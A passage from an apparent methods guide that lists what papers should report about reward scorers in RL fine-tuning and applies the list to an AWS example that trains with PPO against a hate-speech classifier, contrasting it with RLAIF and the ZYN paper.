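2. **Label provenance.** If the scorer learned from labels, the paper should state who or what made them, for which task, and on what kind of text.
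3. **The criteria it was shown.** The paper should print the full instructions to a judge model, or state that the scorer receives none.
4. **Distillation.** If a judge model made the labels and a smaller model learned to reproduce them, the reader needs to know about both.
5. **The independent measure.** The paper should name a test that didn't supply the reward, and say whether it covers qualities that the reward ignores.

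All of this can be stated briefly. Faal and colleagues cover the first two points in their introduction, where they write that their reward is a toxicity classifier trained on human-annotated comments. Their paper predates the term RLAIF and is clear without it.

For the AWS example, the entries would be:

| Item | AWS's worked example |
|---|---|
| Scorer | R4 Target, reading the prompt and summary together. The intended reward is the "not hate" logit, but the printed loop takes the higher of the two logits. |
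| Label provenance | People, who labelled texts for hate speech. They did not judge summaries. |
| Criteria shown | None |
| Distillation | None from a judge model. The classifier learned directly from human labels. |
| Independent measure | None. R4 Target scored ten samples before training and ten after. |

The run is accurately described as "PPO with a hate-speech classifier trained on human labels". If AWS had used its Claude function to supply the reward instead, the example would have been direct RLAIF, and R4 Target could have served as a separate test. *ZYN* (2023) used that arrangement. Its reward came from a language model, Flan-T5-large, answering the question "Does this text contain toxic speech?" R4 Target and a second hate-speech classifier then scored the results, and both found less hate speech after training. AWS would still have needed someone to check the summaries for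 accuracy, because none of these scorers measures it.
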